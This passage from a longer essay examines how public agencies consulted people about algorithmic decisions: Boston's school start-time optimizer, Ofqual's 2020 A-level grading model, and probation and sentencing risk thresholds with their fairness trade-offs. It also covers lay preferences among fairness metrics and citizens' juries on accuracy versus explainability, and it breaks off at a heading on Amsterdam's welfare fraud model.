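OPTN asked for comments after it changed the lung score, but Boston Public Schools and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, consulted the public first. Boston surveyed families about start times before an optimizer set a new timetable, and Ofqual asked about its aims before it used a formula to award grades in a year without exams. Both heard from thousands of people, and both algorithms did most of what officials wanted. Boston still dropped its timetable about two weeks after announcing it, and Ofqual abandoned its A-level grades after four days.

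### What Boston asked families

A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. In 1990 Boston put its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate the times every five years, but never did. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019), written by the MIT researchers who built the optimizer, describes the result. About 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. Elementary schools started later in richer neighborhoods, and poorer high school students were more likely to start before 7:30. Transport took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

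The district's survey asked parents and staff to rate 11 start times, every 15 minutes from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports replies from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Officials also met about 400 students and residents, and 1,660 people filled in an online form. The slides give a total of roughly 20,000 people "engaged," but about half of that number must be website views.

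Start times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but opinions varied widely. At one large elementary school, where 76 parents answered, every option had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. People agreed more in meetings and comments, where they talked about general goals. They wanted teenagers to start later, young children to get home before 4:00, and any savings on buses to go to classrooms.

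### From the answers to an objective function

The researchers first tried to use the ratings directly. They rescaled each person's answers so that her favorite time scored 1 and her least favorite scored 0, and averaged the scores within each school, counting a parent twice as much as a staff member. The rescaling made answers comparable between people who use the scale differently, but it erased how strongly they felt. Suppose one parent rates 7:15 a 1 and 8:15 a 7, because she can't leave work to collect a child at 2:00. Another parent rates them 5 and 6. If these are their lowest and highest ratings, both parents get 0 for 7:15 and 1 for 8:15.

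Bertsimas and colleagues found that each additional point on the resulting satisfaction score could require dozens of extra buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district decided that an average of such divided opinions meant little, and mostly stopped trying to maximize it. It turned to the broader goals instead:

- as many high school students as possible starting after 8:00
- as few elementary pupils as possible finishing after 4:00
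- priority for schools with many special education students
- lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms

It also wanted to achieve all of these equitably.

The objective function assigns a penalty to every possible start time at each school. The penalty for a 7:30 start at a high school, for example, rises with the number of students who attend it. Every pair of schools also has a penalty that depends on both their start times, because one bus can serve both only if the second trip begins late enough after the first. This penalty is lowest when the bus can go straight from one trip to the other, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the wait grows. The district sets the weight on each goal, and the optimizer searches for the timetable with the lowest total penalty. Officials told WBUR (*BPS reschedules start times, parents push back*, 2017) that there were 1.8 octodecillion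 possible arrangements, too many to check. The program therefore picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the total stops falling.

The researchers had also explored a cost for moving a school away from its current time, but limiting change was not one of the district's four main goals. For example, an elementary school that runs from 9:30 to 4:10 could finish before 4:00 by starting at 9:15, or by starting at 7:15 and ending at 1:55. Both options satisfy the goal on late dismissals equally well, so bus costs could decide between them. If the school has 400 pupils and the 7:15 start saves three buses, that start would shift the school day by 900 pupil-hours, compared with 100 for the 9:15 start. A formula that counted those hours would favor the 7:15 start only if saving a bus was worth more than about 267 pupil-hours. If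 the hours had no weight, any saving on buses would be enough.

### The timetable and the protests

In December 2017 the School Committee, which governs the district, unanimously adopted a policy of optimizing future timetables for the agreed criteria. The new timetable did well on those criteria. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The researchers estimated that it would free as much as $18 million for classrooms.

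Families looked up their own schools in the plan, which would change the times of 105 of the 125 schools, according to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15, WBUR (2017) reported, and Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* described many families whose day would begin two hours earlier. Hundreds of parents packed a School Committee meeting. "Your algorithm does not value our kids," one parent, Erin Birmingham, told officials, in a news report that the parent group QUEST reproduced. City councilors, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also objected, saying the plan would disrupt jobs, raise childcare bills and strain young children, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't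 Change Start Times in 2018*.

The childcare complaint also cast doubt on the savings. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) reported that officials had moved elementary schools earlier to hold down the cost of later high school starts. A parent who then had to pay for two more hours of after-school care would have been covering part of the bus budget herself, but the objective function counted the district's spending and not hers.

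By December 15, Superintendent Tommy Chang was reconsidering the timetable (Associated Press, 2017). A week later he withdrew it, writing that it had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

### An unfair timetable or a hidden trade-off

Bertsimas and colleagues see the old timetable as the injustice because it had lasted for decades, it treated poorer teenagers worse, and piecemeal changes tended to favor the best-connected schools. They hoped an optimizer would let officials decide by an agreed standard instead of yielding to the loudest complaints. On this view, the protest preserved a timetable that nobody would have designed. The survey offers some support for this view, since schools with more disadvantaged students returned fewer responses. If turnout at the protests followed the same pattern, the families with the most to gain from the change may have been underrepresented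 there.

The NAACP and others said Boston's new school timetable would disproportionately harm families of color. A poor family can include both a teenager who needs more sleep and a six-year-old who needs somebody at home at 2:00 p.m. The researchers acknowledge that the survey could not show whether families with different incomes and work schedules wanted different times for younger children. Although the district had good evidence that the old timetable was unfair to teenagers, its evidence that the new one was fair to everybody else was much weaker.

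The district's November presentation to the School Committee had a section on trade-offs, so the other view, that families had never seen the trade-off, is slightly too strong. But survey respondents said only how they felt about each time on its own, not how much earlier they would send a young child to school so that teenagers could start later. Parents also could not answer that for their own school until the district announced its time. This evidence doesn't justify calling the parents opponents of later high school starts, since many objected to how the district proposed to make those starts possible.

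### What Ofqual asked

The British government cancelled that summer's exams on March 18, 2020. In England these included A levels, which decide university places at 18, and GCSEs, taken at 16. Teachers would instead estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Ofqual would then "standardize" the estimates so that a grade meant the same thing at every school.

Ofqual consulted the public from April 15 to 29. Its *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) reports 12,623 replies, including 4,325 from parents, 3,849 from teachers answering for themselves, 1,939 from students and 1,073 from schools and colleges. Not everyone answered every question, and Ofqual noted that the replies did not necessarily represent the public or any group.

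| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The aims of standardization | 89% | 5% |
| Emphasizing a school's past results is likely to be fairest | 54% | 33% |
| Ignoring whether a school's results have been rising or falling | 45% | 27% |
| Leaving teachers' rankings unadjusted for possible bias | 64% | 17% |

Respondents accepted or rejected five aims as a package. Students should get the grades they would most likely have achieved in exams. The method should be the same for as many of them as possible, protect them from systematic advantage or disadvantage, be practical for exam boards to carry out on time, and be easy to explain. After the consultation, Ofqual made clear that ease of explanation mattered less than the other aims.

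Support fell as the questions got closer to the actual formula. Respondents also predicted what would go wrong. One teacher worried that students who would have excelled would suffer for their predecessors' poor results. A teachers' group warned that relying on past results would hurt improving schools, which often serve poor communities. A university doubted that the method could recognize talented students who were outliers at their schools. Ofqual was still testing models in April and May, so none of them could see what a formula would do.

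### How the model set a school's grades

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the calculation for an example school with 35 students in one A-level subject. The grades run from A* down to E, and U is a fail.

The model starts with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, when 6.7 percent of its students got an A*. It then checks whether this year's students are stronger, using national data on how students with given GCSE results usually do at A level. Based on their GCSE results, 5.2 percent of the school's earlier students should have got an A*, and 6.5 percent of the current ones should. The model multiplies the 1.3-point difference by 0.89, because only 89 percent of the current students had usable GCSE records, and adds the result to the school's record. (It uses the lower of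 the current and past shares.) The forecast is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9 percent, or three students out of 35. The model forecasts the other grades the same way.

| Grade or better | School's past results | Adjustment for this year's students | Forecast | Students out of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | +1.2 | 7.9% | 3 |
| B | 42.7% | +4.8 | 47.5% | 17 |
| C | 74.2% | +4.9 | 79.1% | 28 |
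| D | 88.8% | +3.5 | 92.3% | 32 |
| E | 95.5% | +1.4 | 96.9% | 34 |

The model then assigns the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. The top three students get an A*, and the student in 35th place gets a U. Her teachers may have estimated a C, but in a class of this size the model uses only their ranking. She fails because 4 of the 89 students who took the subject in earlier years failed, and the model uses those results to set the number of U grades in her class.

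In the last step, exam boards turned each student's position into a notional mark and set national grade boundaries so that each subject's overall results matched a national prediction. This could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

Statistics of this kind are unreliable for small groups, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in the earlier years, which stays low if either number is low. If the mean was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the teachers' grades with its own forecast, and above 15 the teachers' grades had no influence. For example, a class of 4 with 12 earlier students has a harmonic mean of 6, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 90 percent.

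The exception for small classes made statistical sense, but teachers' estimates were generous. They would have put 37.7 percent of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2 percent in 2019. Students in small classes kept much of that increase. About 69 percent of the schools entering students for music fell under the rule for the smallest groups, compared with 9 percent for mathematics. Ofqual had expected this and considered lowering everyone's grades to compensate, but decided against it because students in large classes would then have got worse grades than their forecasts justified.

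### Results day and the reversal

Students received their A-level grades on August 13. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) stressed that results at A and above had risen by 2.4 percentage points since 2019, and that 96.4 percent of grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. But about 39 percent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade, and a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

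The share of grades at A or above rose by nearly 5 points at independent schools, about 2 points at comprehensive schools, and hardly at all at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools tend to have smaller classes than colleges, so the small-class exception probably explains part of the difference. Ofqual had found no evidence that the process introduced bias against demographic or socioeconomic groups, but that was little comfort to college students whose friends at independent schools had kept their teachers' grades.

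On August 17, after student protests, Ofqual and the government gave way. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) set out a new rule that gave students the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one. At least 37.7 percent of A-level grades would therefore be A or above, a share Ofqual had called implausible. Students from 2019 now had lower grades than equally able students from 2020, the unfairness between years that standardization was meant to prevent.

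### Why support for the aims did not last

Chang had said of later high school starts that "that's what the community has asked for," in Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. He was right about the goal, but each agency treated approval of a goal as approval of the sacrifices its formula imposed. A parent can want teenagers to sleep longer and still refuse a 7:15 start for her six-year-old, because supporting that goal doesn't settle whose schedule should change to achieve it. Similarly, a student can want grades to mean the same at every school without agreeing to fail because of students she never met.

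Poor sampling is a weaker explanation. Boston heard too little from disadvantaged families, and Ofqual's respondents were volunteers. But Boston's plan went against the preferences of people who did answer. Families at the Henderson school, which WBUR featured in its report on the first objections, had overwhelmingly preferred to start between 8:00 and 8:30. In England, 95 percent of teachers and 88 percent of parents backed the aims, so reweighting those two groups could not have produced a majority against the aims. Hearing from more students might have made some difference, since 64 percent of those in Year 11 and above supported collecting teachers' grades and rankings, compared with 82 percent of all respondents.

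The questions were a bigger problem, because Boston asked about times without their trade-offs and Ofqual asked for one verdict on five aims that could conflict. On March 31, two weeks before the consultation, the education secretary had directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. This constraint did the most damage, and it was not among the five aims. The first aim arguably implied it, since exams would probably have produced a similar distribution, but few parents would have worked out what it meant for students whose teachers had already estimated their grades.

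A better model could not have avoided that conflict. Returning to the 2019 distribution would have lowered A-level grades by about half a grade on average from teachers' estimates, whichever students the model downgraded. This figure comes from adding up the gaps between those estimates and the 2019 results at every grade. Better predictions would have spared some students absurd results, though. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries, predictions were within one grade for more than 90 percent of students in 51 of 55 subjects. The tests assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly, although earlier research had found correlations of only 0.76 to 0.85 between teachers' estimates and actual grades. In Boston, the optimizer worked as designed, and the fault was in the measures the district had chosen.

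Self-interest seems to explain only part of the opposition. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, told K-12 Dive that parents find it hard to see the big picture when a change hurts their own children. England's remedy worked politically because it lowered nobody's grade. But people had raised the main objections to Ofqual's model in April, before anyone knew who would lose. Some teachers even accepted that Ofqual should ignore rising results, although their own schools would have benefited from counting them.

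Boston accepted another algorithm from the same researchers. In 2017 their routing program took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million, while the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that the city still used it to route the whole system two years later, with staff adjusting the results. Families didn't reject optimization itself, though the routing program also required much less change from them.

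### What simulated results could have shown

The researchers had explored tens of thousands of trade-offs, so before the vote Boston could have shown families three or four complete timetables, with each school's start time and the number of children whose day would shift by more than an hour. One timetable could have capped every shift at 60 minutes and included the number of extra buses required. Parents could then have said whether the cap was worth the money. Many would still have protested, and a published list would have helped them organize, but the district would have heard their objections while it could still work out what changes would cost.

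In April, Ofqual could not have previewed real grades, because teachers did not submit their estimates until June, but it could have run candidate models on the 2019 exams, where it knew the true results, and shown the public some of the mistakes. For example, it could have reported how many students who earned an A* the model would have denied one because nobody at their school had recently achieved it, and how many who passed it would have failed. Ofqual ran tests like these but did not publish them until results day, mostly as accuracy rates by subject. A respondent who saw that a model was within one grade for 90 percent of students might well approve, but she might answer differently if she also saw that up to one student in ten would be two or more grades out, and read about the student in 35th place.

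By June, Ofqual could also have compared the forecasts with the teachers' actual estimates and counted the likely downgrades at private schools, comprehensives and colleges. This would have left about two months to reconsider the small-class rule or to design an appeal for students whose grades made no sense. Ofqual had proposed in its consultation to allow appeals only over errors in the data or process, so a student could not have argued that the model had predicted her grade wrongly.

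## Setting thresholds and dividing errors between groups

Ofqual had to accept that some students would get the wrong grade. An agency that flags people for supervision or investigation also has to accept some errors. It can use a short formula to turn its judgment of how bad each kind of error is into a threshold for flagging people.

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose a model gives each person a probability *p* of committing a serious crime. Let C_FP stand for the harm done by a false positive and C_FN for the harm done by a false negative. If the agency flags someone, it has a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves her alone, the expected harm is *p* × C_FN. It should flag her when leaving her alone is worse:

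*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally bad, and 1/11, or about 9 percent, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging 11 people who each have a 1 in 11 chance avoids one miss and causes ten false alarms, on average, and at that ratio the harm avoided equals the harm caused.

In an invented example, a model estimates how likely each of 1,000 people is to commit a serious crime. It gives 500 people a probability of 5 percent, 240 a probability of 15 percent, 140 a probability of 30 percent, 80 a probability of 60 percent and 40 a probability of 80 percent. If these probabilities are right, 183 of the 1,000 will commit a serious crime.

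| A miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | People flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third as bad | 75% | 40 | 8 | 151 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 120 | 40 | 103 |
| 2.6 times as bad | 28% | 260 | 138 | 61 |
| Ten times as bad | 9% | 500 | 342 | 25 |

The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that flagging a person prevents the harm. If supervision prevents only half of the crimes, flagging someone who would commit one does half as much good, so a ratio of ten becomes five. The threshold rises to 17 percent, and the agency flags 260 people instead of 500. The people who set the ratio therefore also need to know how well the intervention works.

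The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from the threshold. A threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 25 percent implies that a miss is three times as bad. An agency that picks its threshold some other way, as Allegheny County did with its mandatory screen-in rule, still applies such a ratio but doesn't have to defend it.

### Philadelphia's ratio of 2.6

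Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department did state its ratio. The department used to supervise nearly everyone the same way, and most people on probation were entitled to only about two and a half hours of contact a year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk*. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on the people most likely to commit violence, so researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built them a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

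The researchers asked officials how much worse it would be to put someone who then committed a serious crime in a lower-risk category than to supervise a low-risk person intensively. The Office of Justice Programs reports that the department settled on a ratio of 2.6. In a simple model with two outcomes, that ratio gives the 28 percent threshold in the table. The Bureau of Justice Assistance uses homicide as an example, explaining that officials thought a death that followed a missed warning was worse than supervising someone more than necessary.

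Few people would dispute that ordering, but it leaves open whether the ratio should be 2.6 or 10, a difference of 240 people in the invented cases. The department's officials chose the number with researchers' help. People on probation could have told them how extra appointments affect a job with fixed shifts, and residents of violent neighborhoods could have described living with the other kind of error.

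### Pennsylvania's decade of drafts and hearings

The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a state agency that writes sentencing guidelines, took years of public testimony on a risk tool but declined to set a ratio. In 2010 the legislature ordered it to adopt a tool to help judges estimate whether an offender would reoffend. Lawmakers wanted to slow the growth of the prison population by finding people who could safely receive other sentences, according to WITF's *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). The commission published five versions between 2015 and 2019. The tool adds points for age, gender, criminal record and current offense to produce a score from 0 to 18.

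Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, counts more than 100 public testimonies from 2017 to 2019 and finds them overwhelmingly negative. At a hearing in June 2018, Jondhi Harrell, the founder of a group for people returning from prison, asked that the "basic humanity of our people not be reduced to a number" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). Other witnesses said arrest was a poor sign of crime because police profile people by race. Probation officers said their departments had no time for the extra reports the tool would recommend. Philadelphia's mayor, Jim Kenney, feared it would put more men and boys of color in prison or under supervision. He asked for oversight and proper evaluation if the commission went ahead (City of Philadelphia, *Mayor submits testimony to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing*, 2019). The state bar association voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the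 tool, but suggested hiding the scores from judges if the commission kept it.

| Objection | What the commission did |
|---|---|
| The state should not use such a tool | Adopted it by 7 votes to 2 in September 2019 |
| Arrests reflect racial profiling | Predicted reconviction instead of rearrest |
| A risk label will prejudice the judge | Removed scores and labels from the judge's form |
| Too many people labeled high-risk never reoffend | Raised the high-risk threshold from 10 points to 12 and dropped a separate scale for crimes against people |
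| Counting gender may be unconstitutional | Kept gender |
| Probation departments lack the staff | Provided no extra money for reports |

Changing the target to reconviction did not fully answer the objection about policing, because nobody is reconvicted without first being arrested. The commission's staff told Pruss that the law required them to adopt a tool, so only the legislature could meet the demand for no tool at all.

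The threshold changed because of an outside review. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) reports that master's students at Carnegie Mellon University found that 48 percent of the people predicted to be high-risk did not reoffend. The students recommended using only the low-risk predictions, and also proposed the higher threshold that the commission later adopted. Until then, the commission had drawn its lines one standard deviation above and below the average score, which put about 16 percent of offenders in each of the outer groups. It defended this method as a way to avoid the "political/unsystematic process" of weighing false positives against false negatives. But the method also traded one error for the other, and would have labeled the same 16 percent high-risk whether the label led to a conversation or a longer sentence. The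 higher threshold was meant to make the high-risk label more accurate, and it cut that group to less than 5 percent of offenders.

The tool took effect in July 2020. If someone's score is unusually low or unusually high, the sentencing form recommends that the judge seek "additional information," usually a pre-sentence report on the person's circumstances, but doesn't show whether the score was low or high. The ACLU of Pennsylvania still opposed the tool, but called this version far better than the earlier ones and credited the thousands of people who had objected, including dozens of witnesses from affected communities. The commission had also dropped a plan for probation officers to do a second risk assessment and report the result to the judge.

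Judges have mostly ignored the tool. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Two paid consultants from a community group, one of whom had been in prison, shaped the questions. Only two judges consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. One judge didn't believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge to check. Pruss has campaigned against such technology, and only 17 percent of the judges contacted agreed to an interview, but the commission's own analysis, which found no change in how often judges ordered reports, supports the main finding.

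Judges ignored the tool partly because the pandemic disrupted training and partly because they had settled habits about when to order reports. Pruss argues that the public's success in removing the scores also contributed, because the remaining note gave judges very little information. A tool that judges ignore may be the next best thing for witnesses who wanted no tool, but it does nothing for the low-risk defendants whom the legislature hoped to keep out of prison. Some of these defendants could also have been hurt if judges had followed the note, because a report can take 60 days or more, and a defendant may spend that time in jail.

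The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still presents the tool as in effect, and the commission has since studied its validity again. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, found that the testimony centered on procedural fairness, race and gender bias, and due process. They recommend engaging thoughtfully with such input, using transparent methods and applying strict procedural checks.

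### Four ways to count false positives

The Pennsylvania commission and its student reviewers used the same data but disagreed about how often the tool was wrong. The commission published these counts for 45,852 offenders. The counts split the sample roughly in half, so "high risk" here covers far more people than it does in the adopted tool.

| What happened | Predicted high-risk | Predicted low-risk |
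|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 10,967 | 19,431 |
| Reoffended | 11,947 | 3,507 |
| All offenders | 22,914 | 22,938 |

The 10,967 false positives can look like a large or small problem, depending on the denominator. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and *N* is the number of people in the group.

| Measure | Formula | Pennsylvania |
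|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / *N* | 50% |
| False positive rate: the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 36% |
| False discovery rate: the share of flagged people who would not reoffend | FP / (FP + TP) | 48% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | FP / *N* | 24% |

The students relied on the finding that 48 percent of high-risk labels were wrong. The commission replied that the tool had correctly classified 64 percent of the people who did not reoffend, which means its false positive rate was 36 percent. It said its figures debunked "the myth" that the tool was no better than a coin flip. The ACLU of Pennsylvania continued to compare the high-risk label to a coin toss. The label does carry information, because 52 percent of the people who received it reoffended, compared with about 34 percent of the whole sample. But a judge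 who assumed that everyone with the label would reoffend would have been wrong almost half the time.

Each measure also gives a different standard for comparing groups. Under what researchers call demographic parity, an agency flags the same proportion of each group for examination. Equal false positive rates give people who would not reoffend the same chance of a wrongful flag in every group. Equal false discovery rates make a flag equally reliable for each group. An agency can also equalize the chance that a randomly chosen member of each group is wrongly flagged. Amsterdam had to choose among such measures for its welfare fraud model.

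An agency can't equalize all four if the groups have different base rates, the proportions of people who actually have the outcome. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 40 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. The table shows three possible tools.

| Tool and group | Share flagged | False positive rate | False discovery rate | False positives, share of group | Reoffenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
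| Tool 1, group A | 42% | 20% | 29% | 12% | 75% |
| Tool 1, group B | 31% | 20% | 52% | 16% | 75% |
| Tool 2, group A | 30% | 20% | 40% | 12% | 45% |
| Tool 2, group B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 12% | 90% |
| Tool 3, group A | 50% | 33% | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Tool 3, group B | 25% | 13% | 40% | 10% | 75% |

Tool 1 wrongly flags 20 percent of the people in each group who would not reoffend. Group B has 80 such people and group A has 60, so the tool produces 16 false positives in group B and 12 in group A. For any tool, false positives as a share of the group equal the false positive rate multiplied by (1 − base rate). If the base rates differ, the false positive rate and this share can both be equal across groups only when the tool makes no false positives.

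Tool 2 equalizes three of the four measures, but it misses more than half of the reoffenders in group A while catching nearly all in group B. Tool 3's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each, but members of group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova proved more generally that when base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalize the false discovery rate, the false positive rate and the share of true cases caught all at once.

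An agency can often bring one measure closer to equality between groups by using different thresholds, perhaps 40 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B. Under the cost formula, a miss then counts as much as 1.5 false alarms in group A and 4 in group B, and a person with a 30 percent risk is flagged in group B but not in group A. A single threshold avoids this but usually produces more false positives in the group with the higher base rate. The base rates may also be wrong. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing.

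Pennsylvania faced this kind of choice with gender. In its data, 35 percent of men and 26 percent of women reoffended, and the tool added a point for being male. When the commission tested removing that point and moving the thresholds to match, the share of women labeled high-risk rose from 7.9 to 14.0 percent, and men's results did not change. So the commission kept gender in the tool. This avoided the increase for women, but a man still scores one point more than a woman with the same record.

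### Which measure lay people prefer

Researchers have asked members of the public to choose among these measures, with conflicting results. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), by Srivastava and colleagues, inferred people's preferences from their choices between algorithms that predicted either crime or skin cancer. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) reports that demographic parity matched those choices best in both settings. When Srivastava's team left demographic parity out of a follow-up with 50 participants, half of the people in the crime scenario made choices that matched none of the remaining measures.

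More recent studies found almost no support for demographic parity. None of the 18 lay participants in *EARN Fairness* (2024) ranked it first, and they did not agree on any other measure. In the most detailed study, *I think this is fair* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues recruited 30 people without AI training and analyzed the answers of the 26 who judged a credit-scoring model by its results rather than by what went into it. Each person spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that explained eight measures. Participants chose which attributes to protect, picked a measure for each, and said how much inequality they would tolerate.

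None of the 128 pairings of an attribute with a fairness measure used demographic parity. Thirty-one used counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only that attribute changes, and 28 used measures that participants had designed themselves, mostly by combining existing ones. Participants also chose attributes well beyond legally protected traits such as age and gender. For example, 15 did not want the model to disadvantage people based on whether they had registered a telephone number.

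Much of the disagreement between the earlier and later studies probably comes from the different options they offered. Srivastava's study could match participants only to measures that compare groups, while Luo's participants could also choose measures that compare individuals, and many preferred them. Someone who wants the model to ignore her age may look like a supporter of demographic parity if the study offers no option closer to her view.

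Preferences also vary with the decision. *Statistical Equity* (2020) surveyed online workers, most of whom preferred a rule similar to affirmative action in only two of four scenarios. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) surveyed people about a tool used in placing donated kidneys. They cared most about whether it was equally accurate for each group. For age and gender, their second priority was equal false positive rates. Even within the single credit scenario, 20 of Luo's 26 participants used different measures for different attributes. Luo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on child maltreatment predictions, in which people used the same measure across protected traits but had only three measures to choose from.

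Luo's participants tolerated very little inequality. When they compared error rates for foreign workers and other applicants, they allowed an average gap of 3.2 percent, whereas experts commonly accept 10 percent and a US legal benchmark allows 20 percent. But the program didn't show how many loans the bank would refuse or how much accuracy it would lose to meet a strict limit, so participants saw no downside to setting one. Their limits may also have been too tight to test with the program's data, which covered 200 applicants. If an even-handed model approved half of applicants on average, the approval rates of two groups of 100 would still differ by 7 points or more about a third of the time by chance.

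### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

Citizens' juries give people much more time and information than surveys do. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of two juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, which considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The organizers selected 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Each jury of 18 met for five days, questioned expert witnesses and discussed four scenarios. Jurors received £500 each, plus expenses.

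In every scenario, jurors chose among the same three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered but not how they affected its decisions. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
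| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave reasons for these differences. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, and patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared getting a kidney to the lottery: "you just need to know that you won." But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors suspected that the data were biased and wanted people to be able to see and challenge the reasoning.

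The two juries voted similarly on three scenarios but not on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance or a few persuasive people, which is a reason to run more than one jury. The witnesses may also have influenced the contrast between health and the other topics. On health, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a stroke charity's support worker. On the other two topics, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them.

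Surveys have found similar views, at least on accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* had people set a slider between interpretability and accuracy for five applications, after checking that they understood both terms. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast their result with a survey of 170 physicians, 88 percent of whom preferred explainable AI. That survey didn't ask the physicians to give up any accuracy for explainability.

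The juries informed official UK guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organizations to consider the context and the effect on the people concerned. Van der Veer and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so no trade-off is needed. An agency should check for this before it asks the public to accept one.

### Whether lay people can set the numbers

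One argument against asking lay people is that fairness measures are hard to understand. Nine of Luo's participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand, even with a researcher beside them, and 29 of the 30 people recruited had university degrees. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) made the task easier by turning each measure into a hiring rule, such as giving job offers to equal fractions of unqualified men and unqualified women, and then tested whether people understood it. An agency could use the same kind of test before counting anyone's vote. AI practitioners have also reported persistent trouble deciding which traits to protect and which measures to use, according to research that Luo and colleagues cite.

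Instability in people's preferences is a more serious objection when it comes from the list of options or from who takes part. It is less of a concern when people choose differently for strokes and prison sentences, because the errors do different kinds of harm. The jurors' reasons for treating the two differently were at least as good as Pennsylvania's reason for using one standard deviation. The evidence supports asking people about one decision at a time, but gives little support to the idea that the public generally prefers one fairness measure.

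To set the threshold, an agency could again work backward from people's choices. A jury could look at the 1,000 invented cases and choose between 40 false positives with 103 misses and 138 false positives with 61 misses. If it chooses the second option, it accepts 98 more false positives to avoid 42 misses, which implies that it considers a miss at least 2.3 times as bad as a false positive. If it then refuses to go on to 342 false positives and 25 misses, its ratio is below 5.7. Jurors who would have argued over whether a miss is three or five times as bad would therefore both choose the second option, which flags 260 people. The agency could show the same counts for each group, including how many more people it would miss or wrongly flag if it equalized a given measure across groups.

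## Deciding whether to deploy: Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and advocates, about Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Unlike a jury that chooses between 138 and 342 false positives, the council did not accept that the agency would use a model, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The city changed the model, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it.

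### A model meant to reduce investigations

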